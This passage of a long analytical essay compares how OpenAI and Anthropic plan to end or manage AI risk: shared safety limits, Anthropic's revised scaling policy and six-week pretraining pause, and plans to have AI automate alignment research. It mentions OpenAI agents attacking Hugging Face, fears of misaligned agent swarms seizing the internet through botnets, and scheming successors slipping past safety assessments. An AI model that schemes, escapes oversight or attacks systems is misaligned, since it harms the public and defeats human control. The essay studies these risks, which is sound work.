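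In the essay, Pachocki treats the problem as a transition and wants most of the attention on the next few years, when people must keep control while machines become far more intelligent. He plans to use an automated AI researcher to help with alignment and to slow development where safety requires it. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established", and that auditors, government agencies or international bodies will enforce those bars.

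Pachocki hopes the transition will lead to aligned AI that advances science and makes people's lives better, but he does not say how anyone would know that the danger had passed. The safety bars would end the need for voluntary slowdowns and would then apply to any later development. Under this strategy, the end of the risk depends on AI-assisted research that has not yet succeeded and on international agreements that governments have not yet made.

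In late November the company began to describe what the bars might look like. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki wanted developers to use perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave a probability pᵢ to each of the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

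A perfect predictor scores 1, and a model that scores 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better prediction, which tends to go with greater general ability.

A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they want to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. Constantin reported that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that each threshold would require safeguards. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

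This proposal implies a different ending from Pachocki's. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports Altman and Brockman's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If so, solving alignment would not end the danger. People would still have to decide how far AI could exceed their understanding before they lost control of it, and revisit that limit whenever safety methods improved. The proposal sets no final threshold, so it amounts to managing the risk indefinitely. The willingness never to build superintelligence also allows for an ending in which the limit stops rising and everyone respects it permanently, but Altman and Brockman did not plan for that.

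Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since it gives no figure for the first limit. Such a figure would be hard to set using perplexity. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predict the next token worse than even fairly small language models do, so a model's perplexity does not show how far it exceeds people in general. Faisal notes that Pachocki himself considers perplexity hard to compare between companies, and that it misses what models gain from written reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its private code, so outsiders cannot check them. The company does propose to use other evaluations alongside perplexity.

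Downes's criticism is less fair when applied to the proposed test for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what a model does. In September Pachocki wrote that people's ability to do this was declining. If OpenAI applied its own test strictly and the decline continued, it would have to stop at the first threshold, wherever that turned out to be.

Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind careless ones. They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". In 2018, the Charter addressed the same problem with a promise to assist a rival, which OpenAI could have kept with only that rival's consent. The new limits need the agreement of every serious competitor, and Constantin found nothing in the proposal about who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

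## Anthropic: leading the field to raise its standards

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The company tries to change what its competitors do without first getting their agreement. Its leaders call this strategy a race to the top, in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and prospers, giving its rivals reasons to adopt the same practices.

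In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says he thinks the odds of disaster depend on how developers build AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with fixed odds. In his view, a careful company could therefore make everybody's models safer, leaving the total risk lower than if the company had never existed. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

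His claim comes down to a comparison. Let R be the risk that other developers would pose if Anthropic did not exist, c the share of it that they remove by copying Anthropic, a the risk from Anthropic's own models, and s the risk that Anthropic adds by making everyone go faster. Anthropic's existence lowers the total if

cR > a + s

If R is 20% and c is a tenth, for example, copying removes two percentage points, so Anthropic's own models and the faster race must together add less than two. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Most disputes about Anthropic are about the size of c or s.

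### How one company's caution could spread

Under this strategy, a company stays at the frontier of AI development, adopts a safety practice that puts it at some disadvantage, and shows that it can still do business. Rivals then copy the practice, or regulators require it.

Other companies are more likely to follow Anthropic's example if it stays at the frontier, since few imitate a company that is losing. Staying at the frontier is also the source of s. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. This is awkward for his argument, because it suggests that Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of its influence. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the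 Frontier Essay*, and objects that Anthropic draws other companies into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top.

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. The estimate does not measure how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals.

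For a race to the top to work, a safety practice has to cost enough to show commitment, but not so much that other companies can't copy it. Anthropic's classifiers met this condition. These programs screen users' requests and a model's answers, and block material that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic could install them on its own at a reasonable cost. Protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is harder. In February, Anthropic (2026) cited a report by the research organisation RAND which found that the necessary security was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. The race to the top therefore works best for safeguards of moderate cost, and a single company may be unable to demonstrate the safeguards needed against the worst dangers.

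Rivals must then notice that the practice benefits the company that adopted it. Amodei's main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also reports similar effects with customers and the press. This is a clever use of competition, but the only evidence that it works is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will mention a practice even if it didn't affect their decision, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits care about.

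Recruitment also puts pressure only on companies that compete for the same people, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A laboratory in Hangzhou that rarely recruits in San Francisco has little to fear from losing engineers there. In the Future of Life Institute's July index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed on existential safety. The race to the top has had the least visible effect on these companies, yet they most need to copy safer competitors if a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe.

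### Who copied whom

Anthropic's best evidence for this strategy is the spread of safety frameworks. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. Anthropic says both companies adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, though Google DeepMind took eight. Anthropic also says that some companies have since installed classifiers like its own against biological weapons.

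But others were also urging developers to adopt safety policies. The group that became METR was promoting such policies in the same month that Anthropic published one. The British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such documents. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have been copying Anthropic, responding to governments, or both.

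Legislation, rather than Anthropic's influence, probably explains a good deal of the convergence in companies' frameworks since 2024, including the updates they made as compliance deadlines approached. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These laws cannot explain the frameworks of 2023 and 2024, which came before them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws. Anthropic had hoped for this from the beginning, so the laws' effect is partly a success for its strategy.

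The difference still matters for c. If legislators would have reached similar rules through METR and the summits, then Anthropic's place at the frontier contributed little to them, and somebody who trained no models could have done the same work. Practices that no law requires are a better test of Anthropic's account. The biological classifiers spread without a legal mandate, which supports it. But Anthropic and three of its rivals have weakened or dropped their promises to pause, and in 2026 OpenAI announced a pause in training about three months before Anthropic did.

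In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By the end of November, the evaluators had begun work and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps for the industry. If several rivals give evaluators such access before the law requires it, that will be stronger evidence of a race to the top than the frameworks are.

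### Which ending Anthropic has in mind

The race to the top, in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety standard, has no stated end. Even if the copying worked perfectly and made every developer as safe as Anthropic, the risks its standard leaves would remain, and Mowshowitz considers that standard woefully inadequate. The standard would also have to rise with each more capable model, so Anthropic could never stop raising it.

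Anthropic and Amodei describe possible endings in other writings. *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, groups the possibilities by how hard alignment turns out to be. In the optimistic scenarios, the methods available in 2023 are already largely sufficient, and the remaining worries are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenarios, alignment takes a great deal of scientific work but can be achieved. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control an AI much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then gather the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building one.

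This is close to the set of conditional plans that Convergence Analysis asked for a year later. In the pessimistic branch, governments bring about a decisive exit. In the other two, research ends the danger of misalignment, but misuse still has to be managed. Anthropic also saw the scheme's weak point, which is that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until someone had built very powerful systems, and by then it could be too late to change plans.

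In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei described a different ending, in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and restrict their adversaries' supply of chips. They would use the resulting military superiority as pressure and access to AI's benefits as an incentive to bring in more and more countries. He hoped their lead might become durable, an "eternal 1991". That would decisively end one danger, domination by autocracies, but it assumes that the coalition's AI does what the coalition wants. By Katzke and Futerman's argument, a rival state might also attack before the lead became decisive.

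In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei calls the danger from AI a rite of passage and looks forward to an adulthood in which humanity has dealt with the risks. The comparison implies that the danger will end but doesn't describe that ending. Teenagers grow up whether or not they solve their problems, but a civilisation may not survive its own inventions. One critic joked in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that the strategy was to pull through at the last minute, like Inspector Clouseau.

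Amodei's November essay contains the plainest statement of how much danger he expects to remain. He writes that people can never reduce the risks to precisely zero but can make them very small with the right choices. His dice analogy leaves open whether he means the total risk or the risk from each new model. The difference matters because developers roll again with every model, so even with better odds on each roll, small risks could add up to a large one.

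| Text | What would end the danger | Who would do it | Ending assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Core Views*, if alignment is solvable | Alignment methods that work | Researchers | Exit from misalignment, with misuse still to manage |
| *Core Views*, if it is not | A halt to very advanced AI | The world's institutions | Decisive exit, for as long as the halt lasts |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | A durable lead for democracies | A coalition of states | Exit from autocratic domination only |
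| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Maturity, with the risks dealt with | Humanity | Deferred exit |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Nothing named | Developers and regulators | Management at a very small risk |

These endings do not fit together easily. Speed is the hardest point to reconcile, because the coalition has to stay ahead of China while Amodei now wants to slow down. He wants to maintain export controls so that democracies have a large enough lead to proceed more cautiously. He estimates that American models are usually 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and in September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Taking even one extra year would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too or export controls widened the gap. Cooperation with China is the last of his three steps and the one he seems least sure of, but the plan needs it early.

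A second conflict concerns stopping. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but in the same sentence he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible as well as undesirable. If he is right, the plan for the pessimistic case in *Core Views* would fail, because Anthropic would raise the alarm and other companies would carry on. The two positions are compatible only if seeing the leading company stop would make a general halt feasible.

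Anthropic's staff may not agree on an ending either. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, mentions her outlet's earlier report that some employees had come to expect humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Such a handover would permanently end human management of the risk, because people could hardly take the authority back. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

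### What became of the promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. It grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It specified the second and third levels in detail and left the fourth and later ones mostly blank, expecting to fill them in as it learned more. Anthropic also had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

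Anthropic loosened parts of the policy before the large revision, each time with a plausible justification. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below. In May, the month it first put the third level into effect, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger came more from large numbers of people using an unguarded model than from a few employees who might steal one.

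The third version, dated 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic now keeps one list of measures it will take whatever others do and another of measures it thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low. It aspires to follow the second list but does not commit to doing so alone.

Anthropic gave three reasons: the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, politics had moved against regulation, and one company might be unable to implement the safeguards for later levels alone. The ambiguity is clearest in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out before such studies were finished. On politics, Amodei's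 *Policy on the AI Exponential* later compared lawmakers to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, because of their slowness.

A collective action problem underlies all three. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

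The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that can replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures match theirs.

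Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic fears this situation, and Amodei describes something like it when he says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Since April, the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and it now says the company would strongly consider doing so. Anthropic may therefore pause in a close race, but this wording doesn't specify what would make it do so.

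Anthropic's policy also allows it to go ahead partly because its own models add little risk compared with the total from all developers' models. This argument is sound if only one company uses it, but if five developers each contribute a fifth of the risk, all five could go ahead, because each could truthfully say that four-fifths would remain without it. The policy partly guards against this. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, must approve the decision, and the company must say publicly if the overall risk is high.

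Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned several promises, including one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Readers of a LessWrong post on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over whether the company had ever promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Earlier versions of the policy did contain exceptions. The 2023 text allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly, and the 2024 text said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. But few people who read a promise to pause training would have thought it depended on rivals pausing too, and the company had every opportunity to clarify this.

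Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision inside Anthropic but was not there when it made the original commitments, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. These goals have had some success. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an automated system that would find ways round its biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported success in October 2026. But a company can grade itself on goals like this without ever having to choose between the goal and a product launch, and a promise to pause was valuable because it forced that choice.

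Anthropic also seems to have abandoned thresholds in too many areas, since a written threshold for hacking helped to slow OpenAI down over Astra. Hacking is easier to test than biology because testers can see whether a model breaks into a system without waiting for a laboratory trial. A policy could keep firm thresholds where good tests exist and rely on judgement elsewhere.

The written threshold for AI research has become harder to cross as the research has accelerated. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall rate was constant or slowing. This is reasonable given the company's aim of detecting runaway improvement, but it also means that AI could do much of the work of building its successors without crossing the threshold, if other sources of progress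 were declining. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled comes close to meeting the policy's definition, which helps explain why the company warned investors that it might cross the threshold imminently. However, the finding covers well-specified tasks, while the policy covers AI capabilities as a whole.

### Slowing down in autumn 2026

In his September essay, Amodei argued that a slowdown now made sense. He had thought it made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thought current models revealed enough to make extra time useful. AI's growing part in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that developers needed that time. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. He feared that within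 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He asked for embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not ask anyone to stop training. In October, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

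The law Amodei proposes in Part 2 would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, and would limit how quickly developers could use new models to build better ones. He wants these requirements to be a minimum that states could exceed. None of them has an expiry date, so they look like measures for managing the risk indefinitely.

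Anthropic's largest unilateral step was to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, was due to start in November and will now start in January, or later if the company is not satisfied with its progress on alignment and on the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

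Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China, so the pause is a real concession by a company that believes in that race. It is also about a ninth of the extra year he wanted in September. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in general releases, but only the pretraining delay has dates. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked how anyone could rule out that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent those weeks refining it anyway. Someone replied that an employee would expose such a trick. The staff reassignments are harder to reconcile with that suspicion, since a company that was only resting between models would want its model builders back in January.

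The other step concerns recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its successors without human involvement or understanding. He proposes a law requiring developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

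The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the offer. If six more generations of models lead to an AI that Anthropic can't stop, he calculates, waiting 14 days each time buys humanity 84 days. Even that is generous, because he assumes that research stands still during the wait. In practice, researchers would go on using the previous model. If the new model makes research m times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days delays progress by

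w(1 − 1/m)

With m at 1.5, a 14-day wait adds less than five days of delay, and six of them add 28 days. Each 90-day wait adds 30 days. The wait improves safety more if people use it to examine a model before that model influences its successor. Two weeks may be enough to catch a crude problem but is unlikely to be enough for subtle ones, given that Anthropic's biological studies could not keep up with releases months apart.

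### Whether Anthropic should stop by itself

Criticism of Anthropic sharpened as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them.

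Some critics also distrust Anthropic's part in writing the rules. In October, a draft AI bill from the company leaked, and safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but thinks this is a good reason not to let the company that is winning decide how fast it should go. Amodei could reply that he is asking for laws, auditors and outside evaluators because he doesn't want companies to decide alone. How convincing that reply is depends on what the laws say, so the leaked bill hurt his case.

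Häggström thinks AI developers should stop, whatever their competitors do, a position known as "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). He compares the industry to a car driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He regards it as an obvious moral principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a good short defence of Anthropic. If the outcome is good 80% of the time when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% of the time when somebody else does, then Anthropic stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60%. The commenter had in mind Amodei's own estimates of the chance of disaster, which according to the comment range from about 15% to 25%.

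The sum leaves out the "raise awareness" half of the proposal. If there is a chance q that Anthropic's stopping would bring about a general halt, and a general halt turns out well 95% of the time, then stopping is better when

0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

which requires q to be above 57%. That looks like a high bar for one company's gesture. But continuing is worth 80% only if Anthropic is certain to get there first. If it has an even chance, continuing is worth 70%, and q needs to exceed only 29%. No leading developer has ever given up its position to raise the alarm, so neither side has a record from which to estimate q.

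## Plans that rely on AI to solve AI safety

A developer that won't pause unilaterally needs alignment research to keep pace with its models. Several developers doubt that people can do this research in time, so they plan to have AI do most of it. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that once AI labour speeds up work on AI capabilities, safety work that still depends on slow and scarce human labour will fall behind. It would then not be finished in time unless little of it is needed or companies hold back their models for long enough. These plans therefore rely on AI systems that nobody has built yet to end AI risk.

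### Each system helps to align the next

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, set out a version of the plan in order to criticise it. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The plan has four steps:

1. Developers build AI agents that can do practical alignment research, such as running experiments and probing models for weaknesses. They confirm that the agents are not scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of their own.
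2. People and agents work out how to align a somewhat stronger generation of agents. They combine their results into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new generation is not scheming.
3. If the estimate is good enough, the new agents go to work, and their tasks include assessing their own successors.
4. People delegate more in each round. They hand over the main responsibility for the research once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

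Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2024, argued that such a plan only ever requires people to align the next model, which is much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. The steps between generations must be small enough for each generation to do the research needed to align the next.

The plan resembles a proof by induction, except that each step can fail. If each assessment has a chance e of wrongly passing a scheming generation, the chance that n generations in a row are sound is (1 − e)^n, or about 82% for ten generations when e is 2%. A wrong pass is hard to correct because the scheming agents then help write the next assessment. The plan therefore depends on e shrinking as the research improves, fast enough that the sum of e over all generations stays finite.

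### Handing over or staying in the loop

Carlsmith uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in making sure that the research is safe and good. A developer could have an alignment MVP without hand-off if the AI did all the research while people watched and intervened only when they saw a problem. In principle, this could continue even if the AI's research ability were well beyond that of humans.

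If people hand AI safety over to AI systems, human management of the risk ends, as it would in a decisive exit, but the AI systems would still have to check their successors. The danger is over only if they keep doing this well, which people would have no independent way to verify. If people never hand AI safety over, they go on managing the risk indefinitely, with a much larger workforce that includes AI systems.

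Small differences in wording separate these readings. A plan implies an exit if it promises to "solve" alignment by a certain date or to hand over to AI "once" it does better. A plan for AI to work "under human supervision" implies management, unless it also says when supervision may end.

Supervision also has a price, which rises as the AI gets faster. By June 2026 human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder, which mentions Amdahl's law in this connection. The law says that if people must still do a share h of the work at their old speed, then

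maximum speed-up = 1/h

If human checking makes up a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. A developer that halved its checking could go up to twenty times as fast. In a close race, keeping a promise of permanent supervision therefore puts a developer at a disadvantage to rivals that check less, and the disadvantage grows as AI improves.

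### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced the best-known version of the plan. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Leike would aim to work out within four years how to steer and control AI much smarter than people. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its efforts.

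To align that researcher, the team would use AI to help people judge work they could not easily judge alone. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

OpenAI defined success for the team as producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved, with a target date of July 2027. Few strategies include both a criterion for success and a date, and having both makes this a plan for a decisive exit from misalignment. OpenAI wrote that managing the risks would also take new institutions for governance, so the plan did not aim to end every danger. The company meant to share the results widely, but this would help with rivals' models only if the rivals used those results.

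OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". This fixed the amount in 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised share. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year into its planned four. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. He then joined Anthropic.

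The episode provides little evidence about whether the plan could have worked, because the team never had the means to try it. It does suggest that chips, the plan's main resource, are easy to divert, since every other team in an AI company wants them too.

### An automated researcher by March 2028

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI's current plan dates from an October 2025 livestream. Sam Altman said then that the company aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

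OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first target. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher days. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as three days of research output, but the figure measures running time, which includes agents that fail or duplicate each other's work.

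People still had a lot to do. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Mistakes in the parts of research left to people are the hardest to see from the result.

The plan differs from Superalignment in two ways that affect how it might end. First, the automated researcher planned in 2023 was supposed to work on alignment. The 2028 version is supposed to advance both alignment and deep learning, the technique behind all these models, so it would also bring the more dangerous systems closer. Second, Superalignment aimed to solve the problem by July 2027, whereas the new plan aims to have a tool that may help solve it by March 2028. OpenAI no longer gives a date for the solution, and it acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full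 recursive self-improvement safely with aligned systems.

OpenAI's public wording now mostly favours keeping people involved. Its automated researcher is to work "under human supervision", and its chief scientist, Pachocki, wants people to stay in the self-improvement loop. But Lehane (2026), writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until" this can be done safely. "Until" leaves later managers free to hand the work over to AI once it is judged safe, and Lehane doesn't say who would make that judgement.

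### Anthropic's version

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described a similar path in a September 2024 essay, *The Checklist*. The essay gives his own best guess at what Anthropic, or a developer in its position, would have to do, and divides the work into three periods.

In the first period of Bowman's plan, the company stays close enough to the frontier to matter and prepares its alignment methods for the first AI that can replace people in most office and research work. In the second, it uses that AI to do most of the remaining safety research. In the third, models are broadly superhuman. Bowman listed no tasks for this period because he hoped there would be none left. By then the core problems must be solved, automated systems would handle the remaining research better than people could, and the company should try to hand the big decisions to legitimate public institutions.

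Under this plan, the developer exits by handing research to AI and authority to governments. Like other deferred exits, the plan assumes that both will be ready. It also puts nearly all of the risk in the middle period, when AI is already doing safety research that people have not yet learned to trust.

Anthropic's more recent statements put more weight on human oversight. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer, writes that uncertainty about alignment means developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The company's 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve its successors would put a short human check between generations. However, Kaplan's argument for keeping humans involved would no longer apply if the uncertainty about alignment went away.

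| Text | What it says about people's role | Ending it points to |
|---|---|---|
| *Introducing Superalignment*, 2023 | Solve the core technical problem in four years | Decisive exit from misalignment |
| *The Checklist*, 2024 | No safety tasks left for the developer once AI is broadly superhuman | Exit by handover |
| *Research acceleration*, 2026 | An automated researcher works under human supervision | Indefinite management |
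| Lehane, 2026 | No autonomous self-improvement unless and until it is safe | Deferred exit |
| Kaplan, 2026 | No self-improvement without oversight, given present uncertainty | Management, with the exit left open |

### How much of the research AI already leads

These plans assume that AI will be able to do safety research. The evidence is strong for narrow tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic also tested a skill closer to real research, which was whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in actual projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose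 from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude led this work under human supervision, and Anthropic made the estimates by having its own models rate the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the August figure alongside measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

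A model's judgement of how much a model contributed is an imperfect measure, but a flaw that stayed the same from February to August could hardly produce such a steep rise. It is less clear what the figure means. If it measures the volume of work, 26% could mean that people lead as much research as before and Claude adds about a third on top. The figure also covers all AI research at the company, whereas the plan needs AI to lead alignment research in particular, and to do so at least as fast as it leads the rest.

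Outsiders have closely examined the acceleration of AI R&D once, in the METR study that found Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic supplied the data over about 11 weeks. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Readers therefore can't check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

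METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If two informed parties can disagree after the fact about whether a threshold was crossed, it will be hard to tell in real time when AI has become good enough to take over safety research.

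Google DeepMind, whose 2025 safety paper assumed that AI might speed up its own development, has given mixed accounts of whether this is happening. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. He used the term loosely, to mean AI helping to build its successors rather than building them alone. That may explain part of the difference, but the two statements can't both be a good guide to how fast AI is changing the company's research.

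### Whether people can check the results

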